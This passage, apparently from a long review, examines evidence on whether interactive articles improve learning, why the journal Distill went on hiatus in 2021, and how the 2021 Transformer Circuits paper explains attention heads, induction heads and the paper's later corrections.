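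CNN Explainer, an earlier tool from some of the same researchers, teaches how convolutional networks work. In its 2020 user study, researchers observed a small group of students using it and collected their opinions, with no comparison group, so the study measured usability rather than learning.

*ReLay*, another 2026 experiment, tested summaries that a language model had written for individual readers. Fifty people took comprehension tests, scored out of 12, on static and interactive summaries. The researchers report a gain from the interactive version, but everyone read the static summaries first, so practice with the tests could account for part of it. They found no significant improvement from practice within the static part, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

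Teachers have used simulations in science lessons for much longer. *Simulations for STEM Learning*, a 2014 meta-analysis by D'Angelo, Rutstein and colleagues, found that school pupils who used simulations did about 0.6 standard deviations better than those who did not. This is a larger effect than in any trial of an interactive article. But lessons include a teacher, set tasks and often weeks of practice, which someone reading alone at a screen does not have.

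### When interaction did not help

The main evidence against the format comes from *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025). This preregistered study used four of Google's AI Explorables, short interactive articles on subjects such as fairness and how language models fill in missing words. Of all the material used in these trials, the Explorables are the closest in design to Distill articles. The study analysed data from 605 adults. About a third read the interactive version, a third read the same explanation as a PDF without the interactive parts, and a third read nothing.

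Before and after, participants answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases, such as a company whose AI sorts job applications. They had to identify the problem in one question and choose a solution in another. The three results below show how much the outcome depended on the topic.

| Question | Interactive article, before and after | PDF, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity: choose a solution | 65%, 86% | 62%, 74% |
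| Fairness: choose a solution | 61%, 78% | 61%, 65% |
| Assumptions in datasets: identify the problem | 46%, 65% | 37%, 70% |

The interactive article did better on the first two and the PDF on the third. On the language model topic, scores fell in all three groups. After adjusting for the first test, Zhao and colleagues found that PDF readers scored one percentage point lower than readers of the interactive version, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). Within the margin of error, the true advantage could be as large as about seven points for the interactive version or about five for the PDF.

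Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy", because scores rose significantly in the interactive group. But a rise within one group does not show that it did better than another group. They also argue that interactive readers transferred their knowledge better, because on three of the four topics they did about as well on questions about other subjects as on questions about their own. That can also happen when people learn little about their own subject. In a direct comparison of transfer, the interactive group did not score significantly higher than PDF readers (*p* = 0.19), though it did score significantly higher than people who had read nothing.

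The result does not prove that interaction is useless, because the questions may have been too few, or too loosely connected to the articles, to detect learning in any format. Readers of the interactive article scored only four points higher than people who had read nothing, and that difference was not significant either. Still, the trial makes it hard to believe that sliders produce large gains in a short reading session.

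*Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (Mosca, Ottley and Chang, 2021) reports two online studies in which people solved probability problems no more accurately with an interactive picture than with a static one, and in some cases less accurately. In a problem of this kind, 10 in 1,000 people have a disease, and a test detects 8 of them but also gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is 8 / (8 + 99), or about 7%, far lower than most people guess. A picture of the 1,000 people can help them work this out.

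Operating a figure may take attention away from the problem. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which the psychologist Richard Mayer and others compared animations with printed text and diagrams. People who had the printed version remembered more and were better at applying what they had learned. They had to imagine the movement themselves, and this effort may have taught them more than watching it.

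Psychologists have also found that interesting but irrelevant material tends to reduce learning, which they call the seductive details effect. An interactive figure can have this effect if it is fun but has little to do with the point. In the guitar article, the median reader adjusted the tuning 42 times, but few played the example that explained beat frequencies. Nobody tested what readers had learned, so it is unknown whether the guitar distracted them from the explanation or kept them on the page long enough to reach it.

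### Figures for explaining and figures for research

All of these trials test whether people remember or understand what an author already knows. Andy Matuschak, a designer who co-wrote the interactive textbook *Quantum Country*, raises a different objection, arguing that figures built only to communicate are weaker than representations built for doing research.

The designer of a teaching figure knows the answer and chooses controls that lead readers to it. A researcher's tool has to remain useful when nobody knows the answer, so it must accept new data and allow results that its maker did not expect. Cho and colleagues similarly complain that interactive articles usually keep readers on a fixed storyline and do not let them try their own inputs.

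The objection applies to some of Distill's work more than the rest. Goh's momentum sliders demonstrate mathematics that Goh had already worked out. But Carter and colleagues used their activation atlas to discover the effect of the baseball patch on a network, and the Lucid notebooks let readers make pictures of neurons that no article had discussed. In both cases, the figures for readers came from tools that researchers were using themselves, as Matuschak recommends.

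No trial has measured whether working with either kind of figure makes people better at research. Such a trial would be hard to run, since research skill takes months to develop and a quiz does not measure it. Beginners may need the fixed storyline first. When Cho and colleagues tested an early version of their tool, some users did not know what to look at, so the researchers added a step-by-step guide. Participants in the final trial rated that guide the tool's most useful feature.

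### An untested journal

The published evidence on Distill consists of readership, citations and praise. The experiments on feature visualization tested whether pictures of neurons help people predict activations, not whether the articles taught anyone how networks work. The evidence for the five benefits in the 2020 review comes from research in other settings.

A trial would be fairly easy to design. Half the participants could read Goh's article with working sliders, and the other half could read it for the same length of time with the figures fixed at a few well-chosen settings. Both groups would then answer questions about settings they had not seen. For example, if the step size is 0.02 and the steepest curvature is 120, the product is 2.4. That is above the limit of 2 for ordinary gradient descent, but training still converges with a momentum of 0.99. Someone who remembers only that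 momentum overshoots would probably guess that it diverges.

The researchers could repeat the questions a month later to measure retention. To test something closer to research ability, they could give participants a new training problem with unknown curvature and ask them to find its largest curvature by experiment. A participant who understood the article would turn off momentum and raise the step size until training failed. If that happened at 0.05, the largest curvature would be 2 / 0.05 = 40.

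## Why Distill stopped, 2018 to 2021

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break and said they might extend it indefinitely. They were volunteers, several of them were burnt out, and they no longer believed that a journal was the best way to support interactive articles. They had admitted many of the same problems three years earlier. Their reasons did not include whether readers learned anything from the articles.

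### The problems of 2018

The editors were mostly positive in their August 2018 update. Distill had had a million readers and 2.9 million page views, and about 6,000 readers had opened one of the notebooks that accompanied some articles. By average citations per paper, Distill would have ranked in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential papers.

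The editors worried most about the review process. Most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors had offered authors extensive help. They estimated that each article took 20 to 80 hours, which would come to 240 to 960 hours for the first 12 papers, not counting rejected submissions. Some authors had also waited a long time for a decision.

The editors responded by ending the mentoring policy and assessing only complete articles, as submitted. They also planned to recruit more editors and to expand slowly into other disciplines, because so few people worked on both machine learning and this style of writing. They still thought that Distill helped researchers mainly by making unusual kinds of work legitimate.

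### Two beliefs given up

By 2021, Distill's editors had given up some of their early beliefs about the journal. The first was its founding idea, that publication in Distill would earn academic credit for interactive articles. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that year, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah estimated that only a small group of institutions were undecided enough about crediting such work for a journal to make a difference.

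The second belief was that authors mainly lacked somewhere to publish. The editors now thought the main obstacles were the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required. Olah told the interviewer that a tutorial might take five times as much effort as a typical paper and count as one paper at best. He concluded that people make interactive articles because they badly want to, and that no realistic reward would persuade many others.

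This argument is plausible, but the editors based it on their impressions and gave no examples of hiring or promotion decisions. Distill was also a weak test of the original theory because most of its early authors worked at Google, where a journal article probably matters less to a career than at a university. Olah's comparison also assumes that a tutorial earns the same credit as an ordinary paper, although Distill's papers were cited unusually often.

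### Mentor, judge and author

Feedback and mentoring remained the largest part of the editors' work, although readers never saw it. On some early articles, the editors had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and writing, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They had reduced this over time, but every article still needed a lot of help.

A journal turned out to be a poor way to mentor authors. A good mentor takes on a few people with similar interests and starts early in a project, but Distill's editors had to work with whoever submitted an article, often too late to make fundamental changes.

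The editor then had to decide whether to publish the article. Rejecting an article after weeks of mentoring its author is hard on both of them.

Editors had a conflict between helping authors and judging their papers, and it grew with the amount of help they gave. Tens of hours of editing can amount to a co-author's contribution, and some authors offered their editors co-authorship. An editor who accepted got fair credit but could no longer judge the paper independently. Another editor could make the decision, but the paper would still add to the number of Distill articles written by Distill editors, which critics already considered a sign of corruption.

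Articles that the editors wrote on their own initiative drew the same suspicion. Few people had both the skill and the desire to make interactive articles, and many of those who did were already editors or became editors after publishing in the journal. Distill's rules required it to publish the name of the independent editor who handled such a paper. Even so, the editors kept out of the journal several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued.

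The editors blamed their burnout partly on conflicting goals and partly on standards they could not meet. They had never set clear limits on what they owed authors, so they constantly felt they were falling short. Reviews became much slower and more like those of an ordinary journal, and the editors were no longer sure the reviews were worth the authors' time. Because several volunteers had burned out, the editors suspected the journal's structure was partly responsible. But long unpaid hours can exhaust several people without any conflict of roles, so this pattern does not show which cause mattered more.

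### Output by year

The journal did not stop for lack of articles. The table shows Distill's output by year, based on the yearly lists *Distill 2016* through *Distill 2021* in ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers. These lists leave out the two editorials. The last column counts entries written or co-written by Olah or Carter, the founding editors.

| Year | Entries | Part of a thread | Stand-alone | By Olah or Carter |
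|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2017 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 2021 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 43 | 15 | 28 | 22 |

Distill published the most in 2020, but more than half of that year's 13 entries belonged to two threads, Circuits and a series on self-organising systems, and two of those entries were the threads' index pages. Stand-alone articles, the kind Distill was known for, fell from eight in 2019 to five in 2020 and three in 2021. The threads' short articles probably suited tired editors better.

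The last column helps explain the complaints about insiders. The editors described their own articles as a "non-trivial fraction" of the total. Olah or Carter had a part in 22 of the 43 entries, and the share for all editors is higher because other editors also wrote for the journal.

The announcement did not affect papers already under review, and the editors let threads continue. Distill's front page lists two articles above the notice of the break, both introductions to graph neural networks, which process data made of linked points, such as molecules. The last issue in Distill's list for librarians is from September 2021. Distill did not resume publishing after the year's break. The home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now describes Distill as a journal that "operated 2016-2021", although it still advertises $10,000 prizes.

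### Why the editors preferred self-publication

The editors thought Distill had helped people by mentoring authors, by providing its free template, through excellent articles by people involved in the journal, and by giving authors encouragement and a community. None of these requires a journal, and the editors suspected that running one made them harder to do.

Distill's editors expected most articles to appear on their authors' own websites, or perhaps on a "Distill Arxiv", an imagined version of arXiv for interactive work. Researchers post papers on arXiv without journal review, and in many areas of physics this had already become the main form of publication.

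Self-publication is fast, and authors do not have to fit their work to a journal's scope or format. Distill's editors also thought it gives people better incentives. In ordinary peer review, authors have the most to lose but little control, while editors and overworked reviewers have little reason to hurry. An author who asks colleagues for comments can organise the process quickly, and the colleagues focus on helping someone they know.

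The editors considered handing Distill to other people but decided against it because they valued its odd, personal character and feared that lower-quality editing would dilute it. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage others from starting something better. These two positions conflict a little, since keeping the name stopped others from using it, though anyone could have used the template to start a similar journal under a different name.

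Nobody started a successor to Distill in the next few years, and Oderinwale still found none in *Distilling Research at Scale* (April 2025). Distill's presence had therefore probably not held other people back. The long gap better fits the editors' other explanation, that few people have both the skills and the time.

### What self-publication can lose

Olah's career is good evidence that explanations can find readers without a journal. Olah, who blogged as colah (2017), reported more than two million reads before moving to Distill, and university courses were already using some of the posts. But Olah was well known by then. A first-time author with a personal website has no such audience, whereas Distill told prospective authors that tens of thousands of people read its articles.

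In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about the Distill article of the same name, Greydanus (2020) reported often learning as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers. Greydanus also observed that deep learning papers were hard to publish without a table of record scores, whereas Distill focused on what a model was doing and why. Despite admiring the journal, Greydanus later helped draft the announcement of its break.

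Distill also gave researchers from different organisations a neutral place to publish joint work. They may not want it to appear on one partner's blog, where readers may give the others less credit. The editors suggested giving each article its own website instead, as David Ha and his collaborators had done using Distill's template. This solves the problem of credit, but the authors have to keep the site running. Oderinwale notes that a permanent identifier, which libraries and citation indexes use to keep track of a work, requires fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep. Distill handled this for its authors.

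Outside review is the hardest part of a journal to replace. Distill's editors accepted that journals can catch errors, give junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere, and make groups answer one another's criticism, but they doubted that journals do these things well. They also pointed out that thousands of papers interest only a handful of specialists.

Their proposal to concentrate review on controversial and important papers would leave other work to informal review, which works well for someone at Google or OpenAI with expert colleagues nearby, but much less well for a student whose department has no one in the field. A team planning a journal for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, made a similar point in 2026. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, the team wrote that informally reviewed work often gets no deep expert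 scrutiny unless it is extremely popular. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, it added that trends and hype can misdirect reviewers' attention. The team has an interest in arguing for a journal, but Distill's 2019 discussion fits its argument, since the paper discussed was already famous.

That discussion is also an exception to the editors' claim that Distill's value did not come from being a journal. Olah told 80,000 Hours that being a journal had given them "a little bit of credibility" for organising such experiments. A colleague who reads a draft as a favour gets no citable publication for it, so they have less reason to build a full counterexample like Nakkiran's.

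### Would paid editors have solved it?

Money would probably have helped, although the editors did not discuss salaries in their essay. At the highest estimate of 80 hours per article, all 13 entries from 2020 would have taken 1,040 hours, or about 26 weeks of full-time work. One salaried editor could have done that and still had time for rejected submissions. With paid staff, one person could also have mentored an author while another decided whether to publish.

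Finding the right person would have been harder. The job required someone who understood current research, could design interactive figures and had the patience to teach both. Many such people would rather do their own research, and full-time editing would leave them little time to write the kind of article that the editors counted among Distill's main achievements. Paying editors also would not reduce the 100 hours of work that authors put into each article.

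Someone would have had to fund salaries, because the Distill prize was legally separate from the journal and the editors could not simply have used its money. Funding from an AI company would have strengthened the charge that Distill was a house journal. The alignment journal faces the same problem. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, one of its organisers judged that company money would bring more risk of bias, and of apparent bias, than it was worth, but was more open to personal donations from companies' current or former employees.

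The new journal plans to pay its reviewers and publish their names, because its founders consider unpaid reviewing a flawed model. This might make reviews faster and more careful. But Distill most lacked people who could help authors write and draw, and paying reviewers would not have supplied them.

### Proposals for reviving the journal

Outsiders disagreed about whether Distill needed to be more like other journals. In 2018 Anderson, writing for The Scholarly Kitchen, recommended an editorial board and a layer of management. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, replied that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishing needed to change instead. A manager could have taken over some of the editors' administrative work, but the greater independence Anderson wanted for the journal would have made the editors' own articles harder to publish.

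Each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer, and the small team never made its methods easy to copy. To make such articles easier to produce, Oderinwale proposes a library of interactive figures that authors can cite and insert into their own papers, much as programmers reuse code. Volunteers could improve the explanations, as they do on Wikipedia, and universities and funders would give credit for the work.

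The shared figures are the most promising part, because they reduce the effort that the editors called the main obstacle. A working t-SNE figure, for example, could serve hundreds of papers that use the method. Shared figures would help less with a new idea, where the author has to work out what the figure should show, as Goh did with momentum. Someone would also have to build the first collection, which Oderinwale concedes would take a lot of work.

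The case for relying on volunteers is weaker. Oderinwale points out that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on arXiv papers, have no comments. The founders' original remedy was academic credit, and Oderinwale argues that without it such projects will mainly attract people outside universities. The editors had concluded that no journal could provide that credit on its own, so this part of the proposal depends on universities and funders changing how they judge researchers.

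## A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits, 2021, and its revisions

Less than six months after Distill's editors announced their break, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on their own website. They wanted to do for language models what the Circuits thread had begun for InceptionV1. That network has no counterpart to attention heads, so they needed new methods. They started with toy transformers that had zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. OpenAI's GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 of each.

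Elhage and colleagues rewrote the transformer's equations in a form that gives exactly the same outputs and is easier for people to interpret, though a computer would run it very slowly.

### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers the model learned for that token. Each layer reads the vector, does a calculation on it and adds the result back. This running sum is called the residual stream. The layers use it to pass information to one another, and it does no calculating itself.

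Suppose the residual stream for one token has four numbers and starts as the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0). A head in the first layer adds (0, 0, 2, 0), making it (1, 0, 2, 0). If a later head reads the stream with weights (0, 0, 1, 0), it gets 2, the value the first head wrote. If it reads with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), it gets 1 from the embedding and nothing from the first head. Multiplying the weights one layer writes with by the weights a later layer reads with therefore shows how strongly the two are connected, however many layers lie between them.

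Rotating the whole stream, along with all the weights that write to it and read from it, would not change the model's behaviour. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no special meaning, and the Circuits thread's habit of studying one neuron at a time does not work there. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. Some heads and neurons seemed to free up space in the stream by reading information and writing its negative.

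### One head, two matrices

Vaswani and colleagues described attention heads as joining their results into one long vector, which the model multiplies by an output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same answer:

[W_O¹ W_O²] · (r¹, r²) = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r²

So each head works independently and adds its own output to the stream. For token *i*, with attention weights Aᵢⱼ, the value vectors, their weighted average and the head's output are:

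vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

h(x)ᵢ = W_O rᵢ

All three steps are multiplications and sums, so they collapse into one:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

The symbol ⊗ is a tensor product. The matrix on its left, A, mixes information across tokens, and the matrix on its right, W_O W_V, changes each token's vector. Suppose W_O W_V turns any vector (*a*, *b*) into (2*b*, *a*), and two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second token gives a weight of 0.75 to the first token and 0.25 to itself. Changing the vectors first gives (0, 1) and (2, 0), and their weighted average is (0.5, 0.75). Averaging first gives (0.75, 0.25), which W_O W_V also turns into (0.5, 0.75). The order makes no difference, so where the head attends is separate from what it moves.

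The attention weights need only one further matrix:

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Queries, keys and values are therefore intermediate steps, and two matrices describe a head completely. The QK circuit, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it does with the information there. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example*, a reader's companion, points out that the formula leaves out the division by the square root of the key dimension. This is harmless because the constant can go into W_Q.

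Elhage and colleagues ask the reader to imagine running the model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second reuses those weights instead of recalculating them. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the reader can calculate each head's contribution separately and add them up.

### Zero layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers multiplies the token's one-hot vector by the embedding matrix W_E and then by W_U, the matrix that turns a vector into logits. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same product, W_U W_E, appears in every larger transformer, because the embedding always has a direct path through the residual stream to the output.

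One attention layer adds a term for each head. Expanding the product, as in (1 + *a* + *b*)*c* = *c* + *ac* + *bc*, gives

T = W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

where W_OV is short for W_O W_V. A model with 12 heads therefore has 13 terms, each of which follows one path from the input tokens to the logits. Two tables describe each head. The first gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the second gives the effect of every attended token on the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

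Together, the tables show skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first may come much earlier than the other two. For example, when "K" came after an earlier "Israel", one model raised the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Other skip-trigrams copy an earlier word. Some less common words are one token after a space but two tokens without one, so " Ralph" is one token but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

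The tables also explain a strange kind of mistake. Suppose a head should learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From "in" and from "at", it attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5, and "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 4 each. The head then adds 2 to "in mind" and "at bay", but also to "in bay" and "at mind". It can't favour both correct phrases without also favouring the wrong ones, because its effect is its attention to "keep" multiplied by the effect of "keep" on the next token, which is the same after "in" and "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs, but did not measure how much they hurt the model's predictions. Other heads, or the direct path from "in" to "mind", can partly compensate. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes heads that score three tokens together, so that "keep", "deadline" and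 "in" can jointly favour "mind" without also favouring "bay".

### Ten copying heads out of twelve

Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's probability. To count such heads without reading billions of entries, the researchers used eigenvalues. If multiplying a vector *v* by a matrix M only rescales *v*, so that M*v* = λ*v*, then λ is an eigenvalue of M. For the OV table, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits.

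With two tokens, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) makes each token raise its own logit most, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 2. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) makes each token raise only the other's logit, and its eigenvalues are 2 and −2. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues is probably copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copy, which agrees with a reading of the largest entries.

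A matrix can have positive eigenvalues without copying every token. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not proof.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" is also careful about whether anyone now "fully understands" a one-layer model, comparing the model to a huge database that people can query but cannot hold in their heads. Even this comparison goes slightly too far, because tokens compete for attention. If "keep" has a score of 2 from "in" and the only alternative has a score of 0, the weight on "keep" is 0.88. If a third token with a score of 4 appears, that weight falls to 0.12, although the table entries for "keep" and "in" have not changed. A head can therefore switch off a skip-trigram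 when some other word is present, which no fixed list of skip-trigrams can represent. The paper mentions this competition only in a footnote. Nanda, a co-author, conceded in a 2024 reading guide, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, that the paper somewhat overstates how fully researchers can understand such models.

### Two layers and three kinds of composition

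Heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first layer, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. Without composition, a second layer would only add more skip-trigrams. Composition can happen at three points.

- In **Q-composition**, the earlier head's output affects the later head's query.
- In **K-composition**, it affects the later head's keys.
- In **V-composition**, it affects the later head's values.

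Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. If one head copies information from "The" to "cat", and a later head copies it from "cat" to "sat", the pair acts like a single head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 144 possible pairs, and deeper models have many more.

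*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* tested whether virtual heads matter by recording the attention weights, holding them fixed, and limiting how many heads in a row information could pass through. Allowing paths through two heads lowered the two-layer model's error only slightly more than allowing paths through one. Because the weights were fixed, the test did not measure Q- or K-composition, and K-composition turned out to be the important kind.

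### How an induction head completes a pattern

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Given A B … A, it predicts B. For example, in the text "Dursley said Durs", A is "urs" and B is "ley", the last two of the three tokens into which the model's vocabulary splits "Dursley".

First, a head in layer one attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token forward. Elhage and colleagues call this a previous-token head. Next, the induction head in layer two builds its keys from the copied information and its query from the current token. In the invented scores below, a match gets 8, the start-of-text marker gets 4 and everything else gets 0.

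| Position | Token | Copied information | Score from the last "urs" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | D | "after the start marker" | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | urs | "after D" | 0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | ley | "after urs" | 8 | 0.98 |
| 5 | said | "after ley" | 0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | D | "after said" | 0 | 0.00 |
| 7 | urs (current) | "after D" | 0 | 0.00 |

Finally, the head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley". If "urs" had not appeared before, the start marker would get about 0.90 of the attention. The marker's value vector is small, so the head would do almost nothing.

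The score between the current token *i* and an earlier position *j* is

xᵢᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev xⱼ₋₁

where W_OV^prev belongs to the previous-token head. The formula compares token *i* with the token before position *j*, so it is largest when those two are the same. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its key for "ley" depends on "ley" alone and contains nothing about the token before it. It can only use what it learned in training about which tokens tend to follow "urs".

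### Testing the account

The Dursley example is weak evidence, since "ley" is a likely continuation anyway. So Elhage and colleagues generated sequences of random tokens and repeated each sequence three times. Only the repetition can help predict the next token. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy, as the theory predicts. This is a hard test, because nothing like those sequences occurs in ordinary text.

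The researchers also tested the mechanism. If the account is right, both the matching matrix in the formula above and the copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head. Selecting these heads for strong K-composition did not guarantee this result, because strong composition does not by itself make eigenvalues positive.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a stricter test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It used a different two-layer model, with eight heads per layer, on text where the current token makes induction likely to help. Giving the induction heads input from unrelated text raised the model's error from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then gave the induction heads only the information they use according to a given account, and took everything else from the unrelated text. A perfect account would eliminate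 the 0.053 increase in error.

| Account of what the induction heads use | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account, as in the Dursley example | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adds that some first-layer heads act on copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

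The standard account correctly describes the main route but leaves out much of what induction heads use. They probably respond more strongly when two tokens match, as "D" and "urs" do in the example. This does not contradict Elhage and colleagues, who called their circuit the minimal way to build an induction head and described heads that match further back. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the two kinds of heads "sufficient" for induction in the small model, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also teaches the minimal version. Students should learn the minimal circuit as the simplest working design.

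The dependence on previous-token heads also seems to hold beyond toy models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that removing eight or nine of these heads nearly eliminated induction in three larger models, though the models were right less than 5% of the time even before the removal.

### When attention patterns mislead

The 2019 dispute over attention was mostly about whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance. For attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues could explain when reading the weights works and when it fails. If a head acts alone, its pattern shows which tokens it uses, and the OV circuit shows their effect on the logits. This reading fails when heads compose, in a different way for each of query, key and value composition.

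An induction head's attention pattern is informative but incomplete. "The head attended to 'ley' and predicted that it would occur again" is a correct description, but it leaves out that the head attended to "ley" because "urs" came before it. That "urs" has an attention weight of almost zero, yet changing it to another token would move the attention away from "ley". The previous-token head's own pattern looks trivial and doesn't show that the prediction depends on that head.

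V-composition can also make the diagram point to the wrong word. A head may attend to "was" because an earlier head has copied information about "waste" there, much as the LSTMs in the 2019 experiments did.

Gradients do not solve the problem. When the weight on a token is *w*, its derivative with respect to that token's score is *w*(1 − *w*), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.02 for a weight of 0.98. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on the earlier "urs", a gradient-based method may therefore attribute very little to that token.

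The paper's interactive diagrams correct for the length of the value vectors, much as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed. This correction makes the start marker nearly disappear but does not reveal composition.

### Learning from the paper

The paper's best teaching device is the order of its models, which introduces one idea at a time. The zero-layer model has only the direct path, the one-layer model adds attention heads, and the two-layer model adds composition. In the Harry Potter diagram, readers can isolate a single head and hover over the pieces of "Dursley" to find the pattern before the text explains it. They can also look up the largest table entries for several models instead of relying only on the examples the researchers chose.

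The companion exercises on Transformer Circuits, the website that hosts the paper, require readers to write a head's weights by hand. One exercise gives them a residual stream of 16 numbers and two previous-token heads that can each move four numbers. The first head copies numbers 0 to 3 into slots 8 to 11. The second copies three more numbers from the previous token, plus one that the first head had already moved there from the token before it. Together, the heads use seven eighths of their capacity for the previous token and one eighth for the token two back. Students learn that a model does not need to devote a whole head to a small task.

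In another exercise, readers build an induction head differently, for models that store each token's position in the residual stream. Each position is a point on a circle, so moving to the next position means rotating the point. With 30 degrees per position, position 3 is at 90 degrees and position 4 at 120 degrees. The first head finds the earlier "urs" and copies its position, 3. The second head rotates this to 4 and attends to that position. This is Q-composition, because the second head uses the first head's output in its query. Like *Curve Circuits*, the exercises test an understanding of a circuit by building it, since weights based on a misunderstanding would not produce the right behaviour.

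The group also released a series of recorded talks. According to the Alignment Forum post *Transformer Circuits*, the paper covers roughly the first half of them. The introduction to Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos* describes the thinking in the talks as very rough and the first few as superseded by the paper. The talks are useful mainly for seeing how researchers discuss unfinished ideas.

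The paper is still hard to read. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda called it "very long and dense and at times confusing", and he recorded a three-hour commentary to help. Tensor notation is the worst obstacle, though the Dursley example doesn't need it. For a one-layer model, readers must track two sides of a product, but the attention scores of a two-layer model require a six-dimensional tensor, with one part for the movement of query information, another for key information and a third for how they combine.

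In his reading guide, Nanda recommends close study of the residual stream, the two circuits, skip-trigram bugs and induction heads. He advises readers to skip the eigenvalues and tensor products, which he thinks give the least insight for the effort. He also says readers should be able to program a basic transformer before they start. This is good advice for a first reading, but the count of copying heads and the check on the induction mechanism both use eigenvalues, so students who skip them must take those results on trust.

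### Missing layers and a faulty diagram

Elhage and colleagues described their limited understanding of MLP layers as the paper's major weakness. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the researchers estimated that their methods could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. Path expansion works only where every step is linear, and MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. The researchers would have had to study these neurons one by one, as the Circuits thread had done, but most were too hard to interpret. The exceptions were mainly about 5% of the way through a model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In a February 2023 comment, Olah attributed the difficulty of interpreting the neurons to superposition.

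One diagram was also wrong. It was supposed to show how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, based on the Frobenius norm of a product of matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To save time, the researchers' software changed the order of the matrices in the product. This is safe when computing eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and B has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), then AB and BA have the same eigenvalues, but AB has a norm of 1 and BA has a norm of 0.

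The faulty calculation happened to measure something close to what an induction head does with a previous-token head, and it filtered out most other composition, so the original diagram suggested that only one first-layer head mattered. In the corrected version, that head is just as important, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model was more complicated than the text had claimed, which fits what Redwood found in its own model.

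Olah published the correction below the article with an explanation of the bug, and a notice beside the original diagram points to it. Distill's 2019 discussion article inspired the space for such comments, although both comments on this paper are by Olah.

### The same heads in terms of features

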